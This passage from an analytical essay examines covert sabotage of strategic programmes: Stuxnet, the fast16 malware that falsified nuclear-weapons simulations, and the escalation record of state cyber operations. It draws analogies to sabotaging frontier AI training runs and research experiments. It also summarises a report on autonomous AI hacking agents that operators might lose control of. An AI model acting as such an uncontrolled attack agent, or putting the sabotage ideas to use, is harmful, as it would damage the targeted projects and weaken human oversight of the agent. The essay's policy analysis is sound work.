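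The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, concluded that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down" in the enrichment rate. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that Tehran may even have gained from it. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasons: the attack exposed weaknesses that would have stayed hidden, and after its discovery Iran had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels.

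The sceptics' strongest evidence is the growth of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, or about 1,500 kilograms a year. Three months of production at that rate is about 370 kilograms, less than 5 per cent of the 2013 stockpile. The growth therefore rules out a long halt but not the loss of a few months, and nobody knows how much Iran would have produced without the attack.

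Stuxnet may also have delayed Iran in ways inspectors could not measure. Zetter writes that it made engineers suspect sabotage behind every fault, even after they had identified the worm. Suspicion slows people down, but it also makes them check their systems, so some of the lost time may have gone into the better security that Barzashka describes.

### fast16 and the falsified simulations

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published *fast16*, an analysis of another piece of sabotage malware, whose surviving parts date from the summer of 2005. The analysis describes a program that altered the results of scientific calculations but broke no machinery.

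The following month Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of the programs that the fast16 malware tampered with, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material had become denser than uranium can get outside an imploding nuclear weapon. It then gradually lowered the reported values of quantities such as pressure, so that the curve on the engineer's screen would still look smooth.

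An engineer who distrusted a result might run the calculation again on another computer. But fast16 was built to copy itself to other machines on the same network, so the second computer would probably give the same wrong answer. It did not spread beyond the network, and it stayed off machines with any of 18 security products. Because of those limits, it avoided the kind of accident that exposed Stuxnet.

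Symantec found code for up to ten versions of the simulation software. In at least one case the attackers had added support for an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, and the attackers followed them. Zetter points out that this would have required continuing intelligence from inside the project.

It is less certain what the engineers saw. David Albright, who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that they would probably have thought their designs were failing and wasted time and resources on a problem that didn't exist. He doubted that bad figures would have been used in real hardware. Symantec leaves open whether the false results showed success, failure or just something odd. When it ran a tampered simulation, the material came out more compressed than it should have been, so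 the tampering may not simply have made good designs look bad.

SentinelOne calls fast16 a forerunner of attacks on very expensive computing work of national importance, such as physics, cryptography and nuclear research. Training a frontier AI model is also expensive computing work, and a saboteur could corrupt it without causing physical damage.

| | Stuxnet | fast16 | Corrupting an AI training run |
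|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Speeds and valves of machines | Results of a simulation | Calculations or data that shape a model |
| What the victim notices | Too many breakdowns | Results that make no sense, or designs that seem to fail | A model weaker than expected |
| Innocent explanation | Poor parts | Bad design or faulty software | Poor methods or data |
| How to check | Examine the controllers | Repeat the calculation on a clean computer | Repeat part of the run on separate machines |

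Sabotaging AI development would differ from sabotaging weapons simulations. A weapons engineer can compare a simulation with known physics and with experiments, whereas nobody knows in advance how good a new AI model should be, so a weak AI result is easier to explain away. But AI developers change their software far more often than users of a commercial simulation package do, and an attacker would have to keep up with those changes without being noticed.

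fast16 may have an even closer counterpart in AI than a spoiled training run. It corrupted the engineers' evidence about their designs and left the designs alone. A saboteur could likewise falsify the small experiments that tell researchers which ideas are worth pursuing, and they might abandon a good method because their own tests told them it didn't work. Restoring an earlier copy of a model would not repair that mistake.

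### Who made fast16, and for whom

Three components of fast16 carry dates between June and August 2005. Such dates can be forged, but the code was written for Windows versions of that period, and its driver won't run on Windows 7 or later. The name also appears in a list of drivers that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, along with other tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The list gave instructions for the agency's hackers to follow if they found someone else's software on a computer they had entered, and the entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

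Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, in October 2017. A SentinelOne researcher noticed it in 2019, and he and a colleague tried for years to work out its purpose before succeeding with the help of AI.

The identity of Fast16's author can only be inferred. The advice in the NSA's list suggests that the tool belonged to the United States or a friendly country, and the expertise behind the code suggests that a government made it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks it is probably American. Zetter says that the United States, Israel or another ally likely made it. Symantec, which has examined the sabotage code most closely, does not attribute it to anyone.

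The case for Iran as the target is stronger, though it also falls short of proof. Albright cites the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, and says academic publications show that Iranians were using both simulation programs at the time. But he says he can't exclude other countries, such as North Korea or possibly Syria. A 2024 report on Iranian weapons modelling from the Institute for Science and International Security focuses mainly on work after 2016, so it can't show what Iranian engineers were doing in 2005. Before Symantec published, Reversemode could not identify the physical process in the simulations in its independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, and guessed that it concerned the strength of materials.

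If the target was Iran, the attackers may have been sabotaging a project that had mostly stopped. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German intelligence believed that Iran revived it in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mainly as computer simulations, which would have been an attractive target. In 2005, though, intelligence agencies believed that the weapons programme was active, so whoever wrote fast16 probably thought so too. The case may therefore be a precedent for the risk Arnold raises against MAIM, that spies will misjudge a rival's AI project.

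Analysts also disagree about whether fast16 came before Stuxnet. SentinelOne says it did, by at least five years, which makes sense if one counts to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Symantec says about two years, counting to when Stuxnet first became active. Zetter argues that the two were contemporary, because Stuxnet's operators registered internet domains for it in November 2005 and tested it in the United States early in 2006. All three can be right about the dates, since the oldest known version of fast16 predates any known use of Stuxnet even though the two projects overlapped. If the same governments ran both, they were attacking enrichment and weapon design at the same time.

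No victim of fast16 has come forward, and there is no evidence that it delayed anything. No one outside the operation explained it publicly for more than 20 years. Lists of known sabotage operations therefore probably leave out some of the most successful ones.

### Retaliation, killings and explosions

Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as part of covert campaigns lasting two decades, according to the announcement of his talk at the Hertie School in Berlin. Sabotage could have affected later events in those campaigns in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

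Iranian hackers became more aggressive after Stuxnet became public. From late 2011 they repeatedly overwhelmed the websites of American banks with traffic. In August 2012 malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. A secret NSA paper from April 2013, which The Intercept published in 2015, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. This is the best public evidence that the covert campaign provoked a hostile response. But those activities could include the severe sanctions that Western governments had imposed on Iran's banks and oil over its nuclear programme, as well as sabotage.

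The killings of scientists happened during the same period as the cyberattacks, and nothing suggests that one caused the other. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six deaths before June 2025, most of them in 2010–2012 and 2020, and attributes them to Israel. It judges that the killings disrupted the programme briefly and that Iran could manage the losses. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani narrowly survived an assassination attempt and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization in 2011.

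Zetter says Stuxnet and probably fast16 were meant to buy time for negotiations. Iran agreed to limit its programme, first in an interim deal in November 2013 and then in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015. Sabotage may have helped by slowing Iran down before the talks. But sanctions were also hurting Iran's economy, and Iranians had elected a president who wanted a deal, so the evidence shows only that sabotage came before the agreement. If events had ended there, they would have been a good example of covert rivalry as a transitional stage.

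President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. From July 2019, inspectors verified that Iran was exceeding the agreement's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. An open political decision restarted the crisis, and no one has shown that sabotage played a part.

Later covert attacks were harder to hide. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. That November, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons programme, was shot dead. In April 2021, another explosion at Natanz cut power to the enrichment halls. Iran blamed Israel for the killing and the blackout, and Israel did not officially claim either.

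Iran's responses are the campaign's clearest evidence that sabotage can speed up the nuclear programme it is meant to slow. Days after the killing, parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and less access for inspectors, although its sponsors had drafted it earlier. Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent, which President Hassan Rouhani presented as an answer to the attack. Iran was then negotiating over a return to the 2015 agreement and had other reasons to increase the pressure, but the blackout at least affected the timing. Iran had fewer working centrifuges for a while, but it ended up with uranium enriched much closer to weapons grade.

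### From sabotage to open war

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and could quickly have enriched it to the 90 per cent needed for weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Esfahan, Natanz and Fordow nine days later.

The Council on Foreign Relations says that fear of a nuclear-armed Iran drove Israel to attack. Sabotage contributed to that fear if it pushed Iran to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. But the link is indirect, and other causes were at least as strong. The United States left the nuclear agreement, Iran kept enriching for four more years, and the regional war that began in October 2023 had already led Israel and Iran to strike each other's territory openly in 2024. Sabotage preceded the war and probably worsened one of its causes,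 but the evidence doesn't show that the war would not have happened without it.

Sabotage may also have delayed the war. Israeli leaders had considered bombing the programme years earlier, and covert attacks gave them an alternative. This explanation fits the timing, though nobody can test it. It also fits the argument that a state turns to open attack on a rival's hardened AI project when covert methods no longer hold the rival back.

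Covert work helped Israel during the 12-day war. Israeli officials said agents had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand and used them against its air defences. An archive of Iranian weapons documents that Israel stole in 2018 described the work of several scientists it later killed. The Institute counts almost 20 scientists killed in the war, compared with six in all the years before it. At least three were experts in the kind of nuclear simulation that fast16 attacked. Israel also threatened other scientists on social media and offered rewards to informants.

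How far the June war set Iran back again depends on what one measures. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies estimated Iran would have needed nine months to build a weapon before the war and about a year after it. On that estimate, bombing three major sites delayed a weapon by only about three months. Albright's team found that the strikes had left Iran with "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants, as Israel National News reported. Both could be true if Iran still had the uranium it had already enriched and could finish the work at a small hidden site.

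The war that began on 28 February 2026 did little to change that estimate, since American and Israeli forces concentrated on Iran's conventional military. Using satellite images, the Institute found that the strikes on Iran's nuclear program mainly hit sites for designing and making weapons, and it judged that they had probably added significantly to the time Iran needed to build a bomb, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). But in May the US energy secretary called Iran "frighteningly close" to a nuclear weapon, according to a headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 5/14/26* (2026). By then, some commentators were arguing that the war had left Iran stronger, a claim Albright rejected in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). This second war followed an earlier open war that had left the same dispute unresolved, so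 sabotage explains little about how it began.

The campaign stayed mostly covert for about eighteen years after Stuxnet reached Natanz. For much of that time, both governments avoided open war, even after shocks such as Stuxnet's exposure and the first killings. But the rivalry did not meet the remaining condition for a lasting state, because the attacks became more violent and visible, from closing valves to wrecking buildings. In the end it resembled a slide to war, though the sabotage was only one of the causes.

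### How far the comparison with AI holds

The United States and Israel were much stronger than Iran, which could not sabotage their nuclear programmes as they had sabotaged its own. Iran's known retaliation hit banks and an oil company and did not slow anyone's weapons work. The United States and China, by contrast, could each attack the other's AI projects. That might make both more cautious, or it might start an exchange like the one in AI 2027, and the Iranian case can't show which.

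Iran's relative weakness also made open war more acceptable to its opponents. Israel and the United States were prepared to accept the consequences of bombing Iran, whereas an attack on data centres in China or the United States would risk a war between the world's two strongest countries. In this respect, covert sabotage between AI rivals is probably less likely to lead to bombing than Iran's experience suggests.

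Natanz was an unusually convenient target. One state organisation ran a large hall of nearly identical machines there, yet the malware caused obvious damage in only one section of it. Several American companies are close to the AI frontier, with data centres in many places, so no single operation could do as much damage. Merging the companies into one national project would remove some of that protection.

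Outsiders also knew far more about Natanz than they are likely to know about an AI laboratory. Albright and colleagues could estimate the losses only because inspectors visited the plant and published the number of centrifuges every three months. Even with those reports, experts disagreed about whether the attack had delayed enrichment. A government that sabotaged an AI project would have no such reports, so it might stop too early, or strike again because it couldn't tell that the first attack had worked.

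Engineers had to replace a shattered centrifuge, but AI developers can often return to a saved copy of a model, so Stuxnet is a better guide to attacks on a data centre's power and cooling than to attacks on the model itself. It may also be a good guide to attacks on the chip supply. Iran depended on smuggled foreign parts, and a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with converters from Turkey. Albright and colleagues thought that such interference with Iran's purchases, open and covert, had slowed its centrifuge programme significantly. Chinese companies that buy smuggled American chips are vulnerable to similar interference.

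Bombing has a similar limit against nuclear programmes and AI companies. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran was likely to keep its expertise and key materials after the 2025 strikes. An AI company that loses a data centre can likewise keep copies of its models elsewhere and still employ the people who made them. Killing those people would do more lasting harm. Albright told Reuters that "know-how certainly can be destroyed" (Miami Herald, 2026). Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in secret for years, but did so on a large scale only once it was openly at war.

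The attackers wanted to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Because Iran had none, they could escalate without fear of a nuclear reply, and waiting would have made escalation more dangerous for them. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear reply. But if Chinese or American leaders came to believe that a rival's superintelligence would cancel out their nuclear weapons, they would feel the same pressure to act before it was too late that Israel felt over Iran, this time against an opponent that could already destroy their cities.

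## What the record of state cyber operations shows about escalation

The covert campaign against Iran ended in open war, but that was only one rivalry. Governments have broken into their rivals' computer networks hundreds of times since 2000. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, knew of no case of a state answering another state's cyberattack with military force. This is the strongest evidence that covert rivalry can last without open war. How far it applies to AI depends on why governments held back, and on whether they would still hold back if they thought the target would determine which country dominates.

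### Counting the attacks

The main record is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began more than a decade ago. It covers pairs of states (dyads) that are active rivals and leaves out criminals and other non-state groups. Each entry represents a whole operation, which may involve thousands of separate intrusions.

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* explains how the researchers code each operation by recording more than 20 details, such as the attacker, target and method. Every entry needs a news article and, since version 2.0 of the dataset, a technical report. Several people collect the entries, and the team leaders check them for consistency.

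The researchers divide operations into espionage, disruption and degradation. Disruption is cheap harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Degradation means trying to damage or destroy part of a target's network or something that depends on it, so it is the closest of the three to covert sabotage. They also score each operation's severity from one, for probing a network, to ten, for an attack that kills large numbers of people.

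Version 2.0 lists 433 operations between 2000 and 2020, of which 61 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent disruption and 10.7 per cent degradation. None scores above six. Other datasets are larger because they cover more kinds of attacker. Heidelberg University's *Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON)*, which includes non-state groups, has 1,265 incidents from 2000 to 2019, and EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) has 2,889 up to May 2024.

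Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen studied retaliation in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, using an earlier version of the dataset that covered 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 of these, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 were American counterstrikes after repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. The other ten responses amount to under 4 per cent of all operations. Valeriano and Jensen call responses more severe than the original attack rare, but they don't give a single figure for how often they occurred.

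Governments have used force against hackers at least twice. The United States did so in its drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. Neither target was a rival state with its own army and air force.

None of the 433 recorded operations between states drew a military response, but such operations could still carry some risk of one. If each had carried an independent 0.7 per cent chance of a military response, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The risk from sabotage is much less certain, because only about 46 of the operations were degradation attacks. By the same reasoning, each of those could have carried a risk of about 6 per cent. At that rate, ten more would have a 46 per cent chance of provoking at least one military response. The true risk may be close to zero, but 46 cases are too few to show it.

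### What the counts miss

All these figures depend on public information. For example, no dataset compiled before 2026 could have counted fast16 as sabotage. Any list of known operations also overrepresents those that went wrong or caused obvious disruption.

Secrecy can distort the retaliation rate in either direction. Including operations that victims never noticed would lower the rate, since victims didn't respond to them. But governments also retaliate in secret, and including those responses would raise it. Healey and Jervis point out that very few people know both what attacks a country has suffered and what attacks it has launched. In 2018 President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to attack Iranian infrastructure, and to steal and publish material that would embarrass Iran or Russia. A later Iranian or Russian attack might have been a reply to an operation that most American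 officials had never heard of. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) likewise suggests that an apparently unprovoked attack may be a proportionate response to a secret one.

The one-year limit creates another gap. Iran began attacking American banks in late 2011, well over a year after Stuxnet became public, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude the best-documented retaliation for sabotage of a strategic programme.

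American military bodies, including Army Cyber Command, also helped build version 2.0. The researchers admit that this may have biased the data and say they can only reduce the effect, for example by using the same kinds of public sources for American operations as for everyone else's.

A government can't keep a war secret, though it might hide its reason for starting one. Online retaliation is easier to conceal, so the finding that states have not answered cyberattacks with force is much firmer than any figure for how often they retaliate online.

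### Why governments have held back

Cyber persistence theory, associated with Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, attributes restraint to what states can gain without fighting. A state can wear down its rivals through steady, small operations, each short of what governments generally regard as a use of force. After enough of these encounters, both sides learn roughly what the other will tolerate. Fischerkeller and Harknett say that rivals have "tacitly agreed on lower and upper bounds".

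In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a related strategy called persistent engagement, which involves operating inside adversaries' networks to disrupt their attacks and make them spend more on defence. Valeriano and Jensen objected that rivals would see these intrusions as preparation for an attack, even if Washington considered them defensive. Their data ended in 2016, when American rules in force since 2012 still required several agencies to vet offensive operations. The Trump administration loosened those rules in August 2018. Version 2.0 of the dataset runs to 2020, so it covers about two years under the looser rules, and it still contains nothing above severity six. This is only slight evidence against their concern because two years is a short test.

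The stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s, offers a different explanation. When two countries can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, each has strong reasons to avoid a major war and expects the other to avoid one too, so each can risk smaller provocations. The paradox therefore predicts frequent cyberattacks without war, which matches the record. It also implies that restraint in cyberspace depends on confidence that nuclear deterrence works.

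Carson's finding that secrecy eases the pressure on leaders to escalate suggests a third reason. This explanation fits many intrusions, but governments have less control over secrets in cyberspace than they had over secret pilots in Korea. Private companies exposed both Stuxnet and fast16, so a victim who wanted to hide an attack might not be able to.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation, and that this is largely why they don't lead to it. A cyberattack takes long preparation and may not be ready when a crisis comes. Its effects are uncertain and often limited. Using it may also show the victim which flaw to repair, so the attacker loses access. A victim that wants to respond with force also has few options that seem proportionate.

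These explanations can all be true, but they have different implications for whether restraint will last. Restraint that comes from fear of nuclear war should hold even if hackers become much more capable, while restraint that comes from the weakness of cyberattacks may disappear as the attacks improve.

### When pressure release stops working

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, and the political scientist Robert Jervis think the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. In quiet times, or when both sides badly want to limit a conflict, the operations act as what Healey and Jervis call a Pressure Release, letting a leader do something without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran had shot down an American drone, Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed 150 people and approved a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran didn't respond violently.

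Healey and Jervis describe three ways in which this could change. In the first, which they call Spark, the cyber conflict itself grows until it causes a crisis. According to American intelligence, President Putin believed that the leak of the Panama Papers, which embarrassed him financially, was an American covert action. This was part of his reason for interfering in the 2016 American election, and American hackers later attacked the main Russian organisation that spread propaganda online. Each side could see itself as responding to the other, though the leak may not have been an attack at all.

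In the "Pull Out the Big Guns" scenario, something other than cyber operations causes the crisis, such as a territorial dispute. States begin using the most harmful cyberattacks they had held in reserve, and victims are less willing to dismiss attacks as harmless. The tacit limits that rivals learned in calmer years may no longer hold.

The last and most dangerous mechanism is the Escalation Inversion, in which the same qualities that let cyberattacks reduce tension encourage a government to start a war early. If war looks likely anyway, surprise is valuable, and a hidden cyberweapon may become useless once the enemy fixes a single flaw. A cyberattack also seems less provocative than a missile strike, so leaders may risk one when they wouldn't risk bombing. Each government knows that the other faces the same temptation. Healey and Jervis compare this with 1914, when mobilisation timetables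 pushed governments to act before their rivals did.

Healey and Jervis also argue that cyber conflict has been intensifying for decades. The American military had no central cyber force in 1988, about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. Over the same period, attacks went from small-scale spying to damaging centrifuges and cutting power in Ukraine. In their view, rivals took more risks with old techniques, in addition to having more computers to attack. In 2008, hackers broke into both main American presidential campaigns and quietly collected information. In 2016, Russia stole emails in much the same way and published them.

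The staffing figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't compare like with like. The 1998 unit only defended networks, whereas the 2011 command also carried out attacks. The two versions of the dataset give a more mixed picture:

| | Version 1.5 (2000–2016) | Version 2.0 (2000–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| All operations | 266 | 433 |
| Degradation attacks | About 40 (15%) | About 46 (11%) |
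| Operations of severity four | About 53 (20%) | 115 (27%) |
| Operations that won a political concession | 4.5% | 2.8% |

Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 operations in version 1.5, while the version 2.0 team puts the number at 266. Moderately severe operations more than doubled, but attempts at destruction barely increased. Some of the increase is probably due to better searching, since the researchers also rebuilt the older data. The figures are better evidence of more frequent operations than of more destructive ones.

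Healey and Singh similarly find that conflict has constantly intensified within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. They doubt that this tells us much about the future, because the whole record comes from decades in which the major cyber powers rarely settled their disputes by war. The restraint may be due to the period and have little to do with cyber operations themselves. Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that a state sometimes wants to hurt its enemy and has no interest in keeping a conflict limited.

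The record up to 2020 does well on two of the three conditions for a lasting state. Governments preferred to stay below open conflict, and their relations withstood even severe attacks such as NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017. The third condition is that hostile acts show no upward trend, and whether the record meets it depends on whether one counts all attacks or only the most destructive.

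### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) explains more precisely why cyberattacks disappoint the people who order them. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher, treats hacking as a form of subversion, like planting an agent in a foreign ministry. The attacker works through the victim's own systems and has to stay hidden until the damage is done. He writes in Lawfare that a victim who discovers the operation can end it fairly easily by changing passwords, fixing the flaw and removing the malware.

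An attacker therefore has to trade off speed, intensity and control, and improving one tends to worsen the other two. Moving quickly leaves less time to study the target, so the effect is likely to be smaller or harder to predict. A more intense effect usually needs more preparation and brings a higher risk of discovery or of damage to unintended targets.

NotPetya was fast and destructive, but it escaped its makers' control and damaged Russian companies too, including the oil company Rosneft. Stuxnet was far more selective, but it took years, and its damage was modest enough that experts still argue about it. In the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, Maschmeyer draws on Russia's five major disruptive operations against Ukraine to conclude that cyberattacks have modest strategic value.

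Maschmeyer (2022) adds that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. A government that believed its rival was months away from superintelligence would have an extremely important and urgent goal, and it would want an attack that was quick, severe and well aimed. Maschmeyer thinks hackers can't provide that combination.

Healey (2022) replied that this assessment leaves out several factors. His work with Jervis gives another reason for caution. Governments behave as if cyberattacks offer a decisive advantage, whether or not they do, and crises depend on what leaders believe. A failed attack could provoke nearly as much anger as a successful one, so if Maschmeyer is right about how such attacks perform but leaders don't believe him, they may launch an ineffective attack and face retaliation anyway.

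### A target more valuable than any in the record

No operation in these datasets was an attack on a project that both sides thought would decide the balance of power between them. Iran's nuclear programme comes closest, but a bomb would have made Iran harder to attack without making it dominant. Most recorded victims could also recover, as banks did when they restored their websites and Ukraine did when it restored power.

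Sabotage of a training run would kill nobody, and the researchers might score it no higher than many past attacks in the dataset. The victim, however, might see the loss as much greater. A four-month delay is an expensive nuisance for a power company, but in a race that might end with one side dominant, the same delay could look like losing the whole contest.

The limits that rivals learn through repeated encounters would also be less reliable. Governments have had decades to learn how their opponents react to stolen emails and blocked websites, but they have little or no experience of how a nuclear power reacts to the sabotage of a project on which it believes its survival depends. They might have time to learn if AI advanced slowly, but if it advanced very quickly, any encounter after the first serious one could come too late to matter.

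The stability–instability paradox would no longer hold if leaders stopped trusting their nuclear weapons to survive a rival's superintelligence. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, whom Healey and Jervis quote, say that the logic that makes cyberwar a limited tool in most situations also makes it "incredibly destabilizing in rare situations".

The weakness of cyber operations is an even less dependable restraint on escalation. When little is at stake, a government whose hackers fail will usually accept the result and try again later. If it thinks failure means permanent defeat, it has a reason to use stronger means.

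One of Borghard and Lonergan's limits would also matter less. States often have no cyberattack ready for a sudden crisis, but a frontier AI project is a known target for years before its decisive stage, so an intelligence service can get inside early and wait. This makes the Escalation Inversion more likely, because once the service learns that the project will soon move to isolated networks, it has to use its hidden access or lose it. Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official whom Healey and Jervis cite, makes the same point about military networks, where an enemy's plans to improve its defences give an attacker a reason to strike early.

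All of this depends on leaders believing that AI will be decisive. If they see it as one important technology among several, they will probably tolerate an attack on an AI company, as governments have tolerated hundreds of other attacks, and the record is a good guide. The record gets less useful the more a government accepts the arguments behind MAIM.

### Cheaper attacks from autonomous agents

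A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs, considers what would happen if AI removed some of the practical limits on hacking. HACCAs are AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without constant human supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group and possibly an intelligence agency. The report's guess is that they could be feasible between 2028 and 2030, assuming that AI's ability at cyber tasks keeps doubling every eight months. These dates may be too late, because later estimates of AI progress are faster. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of about four months from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

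The paper argues that attacks would probably become more frequent, mainly because access to rival networks would require less skilled labor. A state now needs skilled people to maintain its access for months or years, so it can keep only a limited number of footholds. It hesitates to use one for sabotage because doing so usually reveals it. An autonomous agent could search for weaknesses, adapt to changes in the network and keep working with little contact with its operators, which would also make it harder to find. A state with hundreds of footholds maintained by such agents would be much less concerned about losing one.

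They expect espionage to grow and destructive operations to become much more practical. Some targets would remain difficult. Many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure valves, that software can't override, and an agent can't enter an isolated network unless someone carries it in or places a device nearby. Even so, the number of attacks matters. If each act of sabotage carried the same small risk of a military response, ten times as many would carry nearly ten times the total risk.

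According to the paper, deliberate escalation would remain unlikely because the cost of war would continue to restrain governments, as it did after NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars of damage without any state treating it as grounds for war. The paper also predicts that rivals would use hotlines and private diplomatic contacts to clear up incidents before they spread. Those channels are already weaker than they were, since the Kremlin said in 2024 that its crisis hotline with Washington was not in use.

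Cyberattacks would still make poor threats, however capable the attacker, because they depend on secrecy. A government can't prove that it could wreck a rival's AI project without showing how, and the rival would then fix the vulnerability. According to the report, HACCAs could carry out the sabotage that MAIM requires, but this problem would make it hard for states to use them for bargaining. This supports critics who doubt that a hidden attacker can send a clear warning.

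The agents would also change Maschmeyer's trade-off without removing it. They could make operations faster and more intense by replacing scarce experts, but the state would have less control. The authors warn that developers don't fully understand how such systems would behave and that operators could lose control of one altogether. A state trying to keep a rivalry covert needs control most, because control lets it limit the damage to the intended target and stay hidden.

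Attribution would probably get harder too, because agents could copy another country's methods, language and working hours. In one illustrative timeline, the first HACCAs might cost tens of millions of dollars, which would limit them to the United States and China, but Russia, Iran, North Korea and perhaps organised criminals might have them one to three years later. If an American laboratory discovered sabotage at that point, there would be several plausible culprits, and the US government would probably suspect China first.

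The greatest worry is an accident involving nuclear weapons. Armed forces increasingly run conventional and nuclear operations through the same satellites and networks, so an agent sent to disrupt ordinary military communications might interfere with nuclear command. During a crisis, the victim could mistake this for the start of a disarming first strike. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves almost no time to find out what the agent was sent to do.

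The report considers three routes from cyberattack to nuclear crisis, through attacks on civilian services, on critical infrastructure and on military systems with links to nuclear forces. It judges the last the most dangerous because governments would have the least time to de-escalate. Attacks on frontier AI projects are not among the three. At present they would mostly resemble attacks on private companies, which leave time for talks. But if armed forces ran their intelligence and planning on models in the same data centres, an attack meant to delay research could also deprive a military command of both.

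## What people do in simulated crises

No state is known to have attacked a project that both sides thought would decide their rivalry, so researchers use invented crises to study how people would react. In survey experiments, they give different people slightly different versions of a story and compare the answers. In wargames, teams act as governments and decide together what to do. In games about ordinary cyber crises, players have mostly held back until the crisis became severe. There is less evidence from games about AI, but it suggests that players who expect AI to be decisive are more willing to attack.

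### What the public would tolerate

In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that people are less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. In a survey described by the political science site Good Authority, respondents hesitated to use force after a hypothetical cyberattack that killed thousands of Americans, but were eager to use it when a conventional or nuclear attack had done the same. The Washington Post reported that many of the roughly 1,000 people in another survey also rejected digital retaliation, even for a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike. The researchers warned that the public wouldn't support a long cyberwar, often out of fear that the United States, which depends more on the internet than its adversaries do, would suffer more.

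It isn't clear why the gap exists. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a paper on how covertness affects support for retaliation, notes that people react psychologically to cyberterrorism much as they do to conventional terrorism, so less fear of hacking can't be the whole explanation. Deaths seem to matter a great deal. When researchers showed 2,028 people television news reports of terrorist attacks on infrastructure, only the cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. The World's *ladder theory part ii* (2022) describes an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which the response Americans wanted depended heavily on how much harm the attack did and who launched it. Support for retaliation rose with the harm, but not in proportion.

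On this evidence, an attack that spoiled a training run would create little public demand for revenge, since it would kill nobody. The same leniency also helps the attacker. In another experiment, Americans preferred cyberattacks to every other weapon offered, including conventional strikes, even when all the options had the same expected casualties and effectiveness. For a government trying to slow a rival's AI project, hacking would therefore be the easiest method to defend at home if the operation came out.

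### Crises with no clear culprit

Surveys and games have usually produced similar results in moderate crises. The Monkey Cage (2018), then a political science blog at The Washington Post, reported on a study that used both. In the game, players representing Beijing preferred to wait, collect more intelligence and lobby diplomatically. The survey gave a similar choice to 800 people from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted to go on the offensive.

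In survey experiments published in 2019, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano presented participants with a hypothetical military crisis and a wide range of possible responses. Most participants who picked a cyber option did so to calm the conflict. This fits Healey and Jervis's idea of cyber operations as a Pressure Release.

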